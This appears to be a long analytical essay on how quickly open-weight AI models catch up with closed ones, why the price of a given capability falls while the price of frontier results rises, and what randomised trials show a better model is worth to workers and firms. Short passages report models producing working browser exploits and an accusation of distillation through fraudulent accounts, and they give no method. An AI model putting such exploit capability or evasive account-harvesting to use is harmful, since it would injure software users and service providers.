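Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. By their count, the time has halved from one era to the next. Among models that reason before they answer, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. Among agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

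A trend across three eras is weak evidence, especially when the researchers chose where each era began and which tests defined it. The comparison of 17 benchmarks points the other way, with the gap smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and growing since then. AISI's estimate of the gap in cyber capabilities narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. These changes are no larger than the differences between methods, so a firm shouldn't plan on the lag disappearing or growing.

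AISI also warned that GLM-5.2's result didn't show whether open models could repeat the large jump in cyber skills that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was a first test. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it had strong skills of the same kind as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which had restricted Mythos Preview because it expected such skills to spread, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But Barry's October article for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, similarly found that GLM-5.3 scored about where the closed frontier had been six to seven months before. So a large jump didn't by itself give the closed developers an unusually long lead.

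A model can be half a year behind and still be good enough for demanding work. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox through flaws whose fixes its developers had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A stronger model elsewhere doesn't make those attacks less effective, though it could help defenders find the flaws sooner.

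### How followers catch up

Budgets alone would predict much longer lags. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. If algorithms and hardware make training 3.9 times cheaper a year, as in *Meek Models*, the formula for waiting times gives

ln(11.4) ÷ ln(3.9) = 1.8 years.

K2.5 appeared less than six months after GPT-5, the first closed model to exceed K2.5's score. Either the compute estimates are badly wrong or developers behind the frontier have help that the formula leaves out.

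Knowing what works also helps followers catch up. The first developer has to find out which of many research directions leads anywhere, and uses compute on the ones that fail. A follower can see from the finished product that a method exists, and often learns the details from published papers or from researchers who change jobs. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that models could improve greatly by reasoning before they answered. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 and a paper on how to train such a model, which other developers could follow. Cloutier and colleagues describe the same cycle in each era, with one company leaping ahead and the others working out how it did so.

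Distillation saves another part of the work. The follower sends a stronger model many questions or tasks, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This spares it from paying experts to write every example or letting its own model fail thousands of times before finding a solution. The follower still needs a capable model to start from and access to the stronger one, and it learns only from the stronger model's outputs.

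Distillation works, as DeepSeek's retrained Llama model showed, but it is unknown how much of the catch-up comes from it. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is a competitor's accusation, and it doesn't establish how much the exchanges improved the three companies' models.

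At a rough estimate of 2,000 tokens per exchange, the collection would total 32 billion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion, more than 500 times as many. The exchanges couldn't have replaced general training, but they could matter a good deal later, when developers use a much smaller set of good examples to teach a model to write code or use tools.

Compute figures don't show how much distillation helps open models catch up. K2.5 used about a sixth of the compute that Epoch estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out eleven months earlier, and scored 6 points higher. If training becomes four to eight times more efficient each year, ordinary progress would account for most of that difference, but it would leave much more unexplained in the comparison with GPT-5. Estimates of ordinary progress also already include whatever distillation contributed. To measure its share,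 a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with material from stronger models and once without, and no company is known to have published such an experiment at the frontier.

Investment and cheaper compute also keep followers close to the frontier. The same budget buys more training each year, and new developers keep entering. Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines all released models in the second half of 2026 or shortly before, and Chinese companies compete hard with one another. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In 2024, when Meta led the open-weight field, open models sometimes lagged the frontier by less than Chinese models did. By late 2026, Moonshot's best model was about three months ahead of Amazon's on Raschka's measure.

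Demand for open models is large too. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. But a host can earn money from a downloaded model without paying its developer, unless the licence requires payment.

### What could end the catch-up

Followers may eventually be unable to match the leaders' spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. Followers that copy a leader's methods still have to pay for the chips to run them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability, since further investment needs real revenue. So far the lag hasn't clearly grown despite the gap in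 spending, but followers haven't yet had to match models trained at late-2026 spending levels.

Interconnects also expects closed developers to gain from continuously training their models on user feedback. A company that runs its own service can see where an agent failed and which answer a customer accepted, while a developer whose customers download the model or run it through another host sees much less of this. Competitors can't get this data from published papers, and distillation transfers only what the finished model has learnt from the data.

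Measures against distillation could also slow followers. A developer can close suspicious accounts, limit how much one customer may ask, or hide the intermediate steps of its model's reasoning. These measures can't stop all distillation while anyone can buy access to the model, because a distiller's question may look just like a customer's. Restricting the release is more effective, since outsiders then can't get answers to train on. But if distillation contributes little to followers' progress, even blocking it completely would lengthen the lag only slightly.

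Open models would also stop catching up if their developers stopped publishing weights. Some have already become more selective. Meta released Llama 3.1 openly, but Epoch lists Meta's 2026 model Muse Spark as available only through a programming interface. The same is true of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Governments could also force developers to stop publishing weights. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

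The lag depends on the best open model, so one company's decision to publish or withhold its weights can change the lag a lot. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, the lag on 3 December could have been as long as Ergo's 177 days instead of 93. Customers could still have rented K3.1 Pro from Moonshot, but businesses that must run a model on their own machines, or want to adapt its weights, might have had to wait up to 84 days longer.

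A developer can also hold back one skill and publish the rest. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June, on three new simulated networks. K3.1 Pro therefore lagged the frontier by about five months, even though Moonshot had deliberately limited its hacking skills.

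## The falling price of a given capability and the rising price of the best

A cheaper model will match today's best one within months, and how much cheaper it is affects how much a firm can use it. A budget that pays for ten agents pays for a hundred at a tenth of the price. The cost of getting any given result from AI has fallen several-fold every year, while the cost of getting the best result available rose about as fast, at least until late 2025.

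### The same result for less

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both trends by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of AIME (a school mathematics competition) and SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs to fix). The researchers multiplied those counts by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, which they found in archived web pages dated April 2024 to November 2025. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench.

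They then fitted this equation to each test:

ln(cost of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + β₂ × time in years + error.

The β₁ term holds performance constant. It stretches the performance scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. β₂ is then the yearly change in the log cost of equally good models. If β₂ is −1.67, their cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

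The main estimates cover only the best-value models, leaving out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price.

| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval | Fall among open-weight models | Part left after cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | too few models | too few models |

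Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The SWE-bench interval extends below 1, so the software data are consistent with no fall. This uncertainty matters because fixing bugs is the closest of the three tests to the work that companies give to agents.

The estimate that better algorithms cut prices about threefold a year is based on the last column. Any company can host an open-weight model, so the price of using one should stay close to the cost of the chips. The cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year, and dividing that out of the open-weight price trend leaves the threefold fall. This remainder includes every improvement other than cheaper hardware, from distillation to better training data. For example, mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671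 billion (Du, 2026, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*). On AIME, prices fell much faster across all models than among open ones, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to competition reducing closed developers' margins.

Customers have to switch models to benefit from falling prices, because closed developers hardly ever cut a model's price after launch. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such cut in their data. The savings come from newer models that do the same work for less, so a firm that has built its products around one model, and would find it expensive to switch, may pay the old price for years.

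Before this study, the best-known figures came from Epoch AI, which estimated that the price of a given capability fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. Epoch compared prices per token, which makes a reasoning model look cheap even if it uses many more tokens to reach an answer. Its data also went back to the first years of the market and included far fewer models per test. The 900-fold rate is based on four models over seven months. In May 2024, reaching a certain score on GPQA required GPT-4o, at $7.50 per million tokens. By December, the small model Phi 4 could reach it at 12 cents per million. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, and a fitted trend line extends this to roughly 900-fold over a full year. Epoch warned that the fastest falls might not last.

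The assumed rate of price decline affects how soon customers on small budgets catch up. *Meek Models* gave a figure of 3.3 years, assuming that prices fall ninefold a year, the bottom of Epoch's range. If prices fall fivefold a year, the same formula gives 5.7 years.

Newer data suggest an even faster decline. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Like Gundlach and colleagues, they priced the result rather than the token, so the two estimates probably differ because the studies used different tests and periods. In one of their examples, a model from OpenAI's o3 series cost 30 cents per GPQA question in January 2025 to reach a score of 75%. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that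 score for 0.04 cents per question.

The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost falls at a rate of 75 times a year at first and 4.7 times a year two years later. If the rate slows evenly in between, a job that costs $1,000 when it first becomes possible costs about $27 after one year and $3 after two. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with costs falling 31 times a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and only 1.7 times for the lowest. A firm that pays for early access is therefore buying in the months when waiting would have saved it the most.

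Two readers raised good objections in the comments on Roodman and Bye's article. One expected the total cost of finished work to fall much more slowly, because work also involves retries, checks and human sign-off. The other, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall investors were paying for, since AI companies have sold at a loss. The trend remains despite these objections, because open-weight models have also become cheaper and their hosts have less reason to sell below cost. But a 13-fold fall in the price of answers doesn't mean that finished work, such as an audited set of accounts, has become 13 times cheaper.

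### More for the best result

Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of running whichever model held the record on each test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This cost can rise even as tokens get cheaper. If a unit of inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Larger models and longer reasoning both raised the cost in this way. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

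Applied to a job that costs $1,000 today with the best model, the two trends of Gundlach and colleagues give these figures:

| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same job at the same quality | $1,000 | $100–200 | $10–40 |
| A job at the frontier of the time | $1,000 | $3,000–18,000 | $9,000–324,000 |

The second row shows the price of a better result or a harder job, which after one year is 15 to 180 times the price of today's result. A customer who wants what today's best model can do should wait for the price to fall if the job isn't urgent, but one who always wants the best model must keep raising the budget.

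The upper end of the second row can't continue for long, because few jobs are worth $324,000 and a firm could often hire people for less. The estimate is also fragile, because only seven models in the sample set records on GPQA, and only five did on each of the other tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra often cost less per task than earlier models, so a new frontier model can be cheaper to run than the one it replaces. The rise therefore seems specific to the period when developers first taught models to reason at length, and it may have slowed since.

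Customers with fixed budgets still missed some of the progress. Among best-value models, GPQA scores on the stretched scale rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 with cost held constant, so about half of the improvement was associated with higher spending. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and software. On AIME, a ten-cent run could match what a one-dollar run had achieved three months earlier, so customers with the smaller budget had only a short delay.

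### Whether the cost of long reasoning lasts

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this way of improving AI leaves a lasting economic burden. Developers can spread the cost of training over all their customers. If training costs $100 million, it adds $1 to each of 100 million jobs, or ten cents to each of a billion. But if each job needs $5 worth of reasoning, it costs $5 no matter how many jobs there are. Ord thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so developers can't get the benefit without the higher cost per use.

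He also thinks reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for that extra reasoning. In charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model, using 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Achieving the full gain from 20% to 80% through training would therefore take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more compute.

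In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord. He accepts that new capabilities can be expensive to use at first, but argues that the expense doesn't last, because the cost of any fixed capability falls quickly. Ord compared models that were each the best at their release, which leaves out how the price of a capability changes afterwards. Suppose the first AI able to rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model does it for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fall fivefold a year, which Denain also considers plausible, it would cost $2,000 after two years.

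His evidence includes FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach 27%, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. The amount of reasoning a task requires can therefore fall with newer models.

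Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and a better training algorithm can make the curve much steeper. In one later study, the curve for an improved method was more than twice as steep as the curve for a standard one, though the study used far less compute than OpenAI did.

He concedes that prices might fall more slowly in future. Very small models may never become good general agents, however well their developers distil them, and heavily distilled models tend to be brittle in ways that benchmarks miss. Roodman and Bye later estimated a faster decline than Denain's rough range of 5 to 10 times a year, which supports him for the first seven or eight months after the dispute. But their estimate also relies on benchmarks, so it doesn't address the worry about small and distilled models.

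Denain's argument is stronger for any particular job. But a firm's needs may move with the frontier. If it pays $50,000 every year for the newest kind of job, it gains little when the price of last year's job falls to $5,000. The burden Ord describes is then permanent, even though each job gets less expensive over time. This will be most true where firms compete for rank.

### Who can't afford the best

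Du divides models into tiers by the price of a million input tokens. The price of economy models (under 50 cents) halved every 1.1 years between 2020 and early 2026, and that of mid-tier models (50 cents to $5) every 1.55 years. Flagship prices (over $5) showed no clear decline, and the fitted curve explained only 3% of their variation. This is partly due to how the tiers are defined, since a top model that launches at $4 counts as mid-tier and doesn't lower the flagship average.

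Launch prices avoid that problem and lead to a similar conclusion. Watkins (2026) reports in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* that GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in 2021 and that OpenAI's first reasoning model launched at the same price. GPT-6 Astra's output tokens cost $50 per million in October 2026. The price of the best model's tokens has therefore barely fallen in five years, although each token now does far more.

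Du also finds that reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much as other models on average. The ratio ranged from 83 in the third quarter of 2024 to one half in early 2025, when DeepSeek offered R1 for 55 cents against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du concludes that the premium reflects market power rather than cost. The evidence for this is slightly weaker than Du suggests, because R1 and o1 were different models and may have cost very different amounts to run. But it does show that a premium can end abruptly when a competitor arrives.

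Firms' total spending has risen because they use many more tokens. Watkins cites an estimate that an agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a chatbot exchange, and a study in which coding tasks took about a thousand times as many. Much of this is repetition, because at every step the agent resends the model everything it has read so far. The same task could cost up to 30 times more on one run than on another, which makes budgeting hard. If a unit of work becomes 90% cheaper but a job takes 50 units instead of one, the job costs five times as much.

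Uber's chief technology officer said in April 2026 that the company had spent its AI budget for the year in four months. About 5,000 engineers had started using a coding agent at $500 to $2,000 each, or $2.5 million to $10 million a month in total. At that pace, Uber would need three times its planned budget. Some engineers at Apple may reportedly use $300 of tokens a day, or $75,000 over 250 working days.

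These cases show eager demand more than exclusion, since Uber could presumably find the money if the agents were worth it. Small firms can also buy inference in small amounts. At Uber's rates per programmer, a company with ten programmers would pay $60,000 to $240,000 a year, whereas a trading firm couldn't buy a tenth of a $300 million cable. But a small firm often can't afford to spend the money before it knows whether the work will be worth it. It also has fewer customers who would benefit from one expensive result.

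Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best AI could become concentrated among users with large budgets if frontier costs keep rising. On the GPQA benchmark in November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models made up most of the top end. Users with small budgets could therefore get good models from several competing hosts, but they needed more money to use the best ones.

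Watkins advises firms to sort their projects by how soon the capability they need will be cheap, and to limit contracts for such capabilities to 12 months. Price trends support this advice. With costs falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a firm that locks in today's price for three years will start the third year paying 25 to 100 times the going rate.

### Whether demand is outrunning supply

If there aren't enough chips to run the best models for everyone who wants them, developers must raise prices or ration use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how close such a shortage was. It calculated how many tokens the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold in large racks by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, then adjusted the result to match real tests. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

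| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Output the chips could produce per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion tokens |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding agent) | 6 billion tokens |
| 128,000 tokens (long agent session) | 500 million tokens |

Long inputs are expensive because the model has to process them first and then draw on them for every token it writes. A sixteenfold increase in input length cuts output by a factor of 40, so a shortage would affect agents on long jobs well before it affected people asking a chatbot short questions.

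Epoch estimated demand by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, which would require between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could meet even the upper figure at typical coding lengths, but only an eighth of it at the longest. Supply for a model of fixed size was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed was growing about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply rises by a factor of 2.9 a year, so even demand that started at only a third of capacity would reach the limit in about a year.

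Epoch calls these estimates highly uncertain. The tenfold figure counts tokens that providers delivered, so they must have had enough capacity, probably because they served more of the work with smaller and more efficient models. Multiplying the 3.4-fold growth in hardware capacity by the threefold yearly gain from algorithms gives about ten. The match is rough and may be coincidence, but it suggests that the supply of a given capability can keep up with demand even while the largest models remain scarce.

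Supply has since grown faster than Epoch assumed. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. That is still well short of tenfold growth. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate from expected shipments of memory chips that two years' production could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best current models, or billions on cheaper ones. Their estimate assumes that companies can build data centres quickly enough to house the chips. Agents on cheaper models would then be plentiful, but there might still be too few on the best models for every firm that wants a thousand of them.

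Developers have already rationed access to their models. Epoch reports, for example, that Anthropic lowered its usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. Such limits affect large customers less if they can negotiate guaranteed capacity, so a shortage could widen the access gap even if list prices stayed the same. Epoch expects that in a shortage the price of frontier models would rise and everyday users would move to smaller models, which would soon match the frontier models they had used before. Those users would keep getting better AI, but would fall further behind the firms still paying for the best models.

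### When second best is good enough

Amazon's open-weight model Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85% (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026).

Suppose an attempt costs $1 with Ergo and $10 with Opus. If an automatic test catches every failure, a firm can try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus. The average task then costs

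$1 + 0.35 × $10 = $4.50,

less than half the price of using Opus for everything. The firm also loses nothing in quality, provided Opus can do whatever Ergo can. Ergo is then useful even to a firm that can afford the better model.

When nobody catches the failures in time, each one has a cost F, such as the hours a programmer spends finding and repairing the damage. Ergo costs $1 + 0.35F per task and Opus $10 + 0.15F. The two are equal when

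F = $9 ÷ 0.20 = $45.

That is 45 minutes of work for a programmer who costs $60 an hour. Ergo is the better choice for a draft that someone will read anyway, or a script whose failure would be obvious. A subtle error in a payment system could easily cost more than $45, which would make the cheap model more expensive overall.

The better model's advantage is larger on long jobs. If a job requires success on ten tasks like those in the test, Ergo completes it 1.3% of the time and Opus 20% of the time, assuming that failures are independent and nobody repairs them. Retrying helps only with tasks that Ergo can sometimes do. Three independent attempts would in theory raise its success rate per task from 65% to 96%, but a model that fails because a problem is too hard will usually fail again.

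A firm does not benefit from saving $9 on the analysis behind a million-dollar bid if it loses the contract to a rival with a better model.

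## Experiments on what a better model is worth to its user

Benchmarks measure what a model does by itself, but in most firms a person still reads, corrects and uses the output. That person may gain more or less from a better model than its benchmark scores suggest. Researchers can measure this by randomly assigning different models to similar people, but few have done so. Most experiments on AI at work compare people who have a model with people who have none, so they don't measure what a firm loses by being a few months behind.

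### Office workers with 13 different models

The economist Ali Merali has run two trials that varied which model people used. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), he recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them through an online research platform. He randomly assigned each participant one of 13 language models or no AI. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. One was to rewrite a junior analyst's report on whether a textile company should expand to Greece. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work, and another $15 if experienced people in the same field graded it at least 5 out of 7.

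The workers' tasks took 8% less time for each year of progress in the models, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 15%. Part of that gain may come from having any AI at all rather than a newer model, because Merali's calculation includes workers without AI and dates them to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute was associated with a 6.3% reduction in task time. This estimate covers only people who had a model, so it compares better and worse models more cleanly. But if compute made no difference, chance would still produce an effect that large about 30% of the time. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms, and that split depends on the same uncertain compute estimate.

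Having any of the 13 models raised basic earnings per minute by 81% in the estimate that Merali highlights, and by 50% in a plain comparison of the two groups. But the average time per task fell by less than 10%, too little to rule out chance. Both can be true because the quickest workers have a large effect on average earnings per minute. If a task pays $15, someone who finishes in five minutes earns $3 a minute and someone who takes 30 minutes earns 50 cents, for an average of $1.75. Two people who each take 17.5 minutes average only 86 cents a minute, although the total time is the same. For an employer who pays by the hour, time per task is the more relevant measure.

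The trial is good evidence that AI helped less with agentic tasks, which required several steps with outside tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Earnings including bonuses rose by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but only 34 cents on agentic ones. Merali also reports that newer models cut the time for analytical tasks by 10.7% a year and for agentic tasks by 4.8%. Adjusting for the workers' backgrounds changes those figures to 10.5% and 9.6%, so the trial is weak evidence that newer models improved more slowly at agentic tasks.

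Better models did not lead to better finished work. On analytical tasks, AI raised the average grade from 3.5 to 4.3, but the grade was about the same whichever model people used. Merali also had 11 of the models do these tasks alone. Their grades rose by half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best averaged above 6. People had improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse. Merali suggests that people can improve only on work slightly better than their own, and that they stop once a result seems good enough. If so, a firm that buys its staff a better chatbot may find that they work somewhat faster but no better, unless it also changes who decides on the final version. Using the model's draft unedited also has risks that a grade on a half-hour exercise doesn't measure.

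### What a four-month lag costs

Open-weight models have often trailed the best closed ones by about four months. At Merali's rate, the ratio of task times with the newer and the older model is

(1 − 0.08)^(4 ÷ 12) = 0.973.

The person with the newer model saves 2.7% of their time, which is 40 seconds on a 25-minute task or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. The confidence interval for the saving runs from 0.2% to about 5%. A firm that is always four months behind loses the same 2.7% every year, as long as models keep improving at this rate.

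That is a small disadvantage for most office work, but the estimate may be too low for firms that use today's agents. Merali's participants worked in a chat window with few tools, so they had to carry out most steps themselves, and a better model could speed up only part of the job. The models dated from 2025 or earlier. The tasks were also short enough for a person to finish in an hour with any model or none, whereas a new agent may be most valuable for completing jobs the previous one could not. At the pace of METR's time horizons, an agent four months newer can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. For a firm with many jobs slightly too long for the older agent, 2.7% would be a serious underestimate. I would still use that figure for staff who mainly draft and analyse with a chatbot.

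Merali's earlier trial (2024) gives a similar figure for a narrower job. In it, 300 professional translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic on texts that took about ten minutes each. Access to any model cut their time by 31%. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut it by 12.3%, and this time the estimate is precise (a result this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand trials). Compute grew about sixfold a year over the period of the later trial. At that pace, four months' growth would cut a translator's time by about 3%, before counting better algorithms.

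The translators' work also improved with better models, by a quarter of a point out of 7 for each tenfold increase in compute. A translator can usually tell quickly whether a sentence is good, while checking a consulting report means going back to its sources. That may be why translators accepted more of what the better models offered, though neither trial tested this explanation.

Slower translators benefited much more than faster ones. Merali divided the translators by how fast they had completed a first text without AI. Tenfold more compute saved the slower half 21.1% of their time and the faster half only 4.9%. By the same conversion, a four-month lag means losing a time saving of between 5 and 6% for a slow translator and just over 1% for a fast one. An agency that hires beginners therefore has more reason to pay for the newest model than one with excellent staff, which could wait for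 the cheap model.

### Weak workers gain, weak businesses lose

Several other studies have found that AI helps the less skilled most. In the best known, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed customer-support staff whose software began to suggest replies. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) puts the average productivity gain at 15%, with up to 30% for novices and little for the most skilled staff. The company introduced the software gradually and not at random, so other differences between early and late users could have affected the result. Alibaba did assign an AI assistant at random to its after-sales chat agents, and *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that performance gaps tended to narrow there too.

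This levelling may last only as long as workers have access to AI. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found that AI narrowed the performance gap between more and less educated people, but the better educated were still ahead in a follow-up exercise without AI. Where AI levels a workforce in this way, losing access to it or falling behind on it would hurt the weaker workers most.

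A trial with small businesses in Kenya found the opposite pattern. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners of businesses such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and shops that sell computer time. Half of them, chosen at random, could use WhatsApp to ask any question of a business adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other half got a standard business guide, which hardly anyone used. The researchers then tracked revenue and profit through four surveys.

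On average, the adviser had no measurable effect. In the 2024 draft, the estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The researchers planned this comparison before the trial, which makes it more credible than one chosen after seeing the results. The evidence is stronger for the difference between the two groups than for the gain among owners who had been doing well.

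The stronger and weaker business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the AI adviser gave everyone some generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more, and some that fitted the particular business. The weaker owners tended to follow the generic ones, which reduced their margins and raised their costs. Among the stronger owners, a car wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and an internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories.

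The nature of the work probably explains much of the contrast with customer support. A support agent gets a suggested reply to one customer's question and can often send it unchanged. A business owner gets a list of ideas, most of which would be wrong for that business, and has to choose. Judgment complements AI in this kind of work, so better access helps people who already have good judgment. The review also describes an exception, a telemarketing trial in which the skilled staff gained most. The Kenyan owners used only GPT-4, in 2023. A stronger model with access to a shop's accounts might have produced advice against the price cut, or a more persuasive case for a bad idea.

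### Experiments across firms

The Kenyan trial is one of few to randomise AI across businesses and measure their revenue. A larger effect came from an experiment in which every firm had the same AI. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) worked with 515 fast-growing start-ups, all of which got AI credits, access to frontier models and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). The firms were randomly assigned to different workshops. Some studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, and the others attended sessions on general entrepreneurship.

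The firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other firms, especially in strategy and product development. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They didn't want more staff than the other firms did, and they wanted 39.5% less outside investment.

The revenue figure needs careful interpretation because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, and young start-ups earn so little that a few successes can change the average a lot. One went from nothing to $40,000 and four customers during the ten-week programme. Still, the experiment shows that firms with equal access can get very different returns, much as factories with the same electric motors did. Such an advantage may not last long, because if a few case studies can teach a start-up where to use AI, its competitors can learn the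 same thing almost as easily, at least until the methods become too complicated to describe in a workshop.

For a large established company, the gain depends heavily on what AI replaces. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven randomised experiments at an international online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by up to 16.3%, but the shoppers in the comparison group had no live help. Where generative AI improved an existing search system or product descriptions, sales rose by 2 to 3%. The researchers detected no effect in advertising. Replacing a five-month-old model with the newest one is more like improving an existing search system than providing help where there was none, so a firm that does this should expect the smaller gain.

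These experiments mostly randomised customers within one company, so they measure what the retailer gained while its competitors' service stayed the same. Fang and colleagues note that industry-wide adoption could increase competition and cancel the gains. At about $5 per customer a year, the gains would be large for a retailer with hundreds of millions of buyers and trivial for a corner shop, even if both used the same chatbot equally well.

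Other trials now under way separate the effect of access to AI from the effect of help with using it. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Adoption in SMEs*, small firms all attend a half-day workshop, and some also get AI tools or support in using them. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a trial with 600 unregistered businesses. Neither trial gives some firms a better model than others, so neither can measure the value of early access to one.

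### Agents that bargain for their owners

When people delegate a negotiation completely, the model's ability affects the result directly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) studied this kind of delegation with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let AI agents trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each employee had a budget of $100. For a week, the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting the employees.

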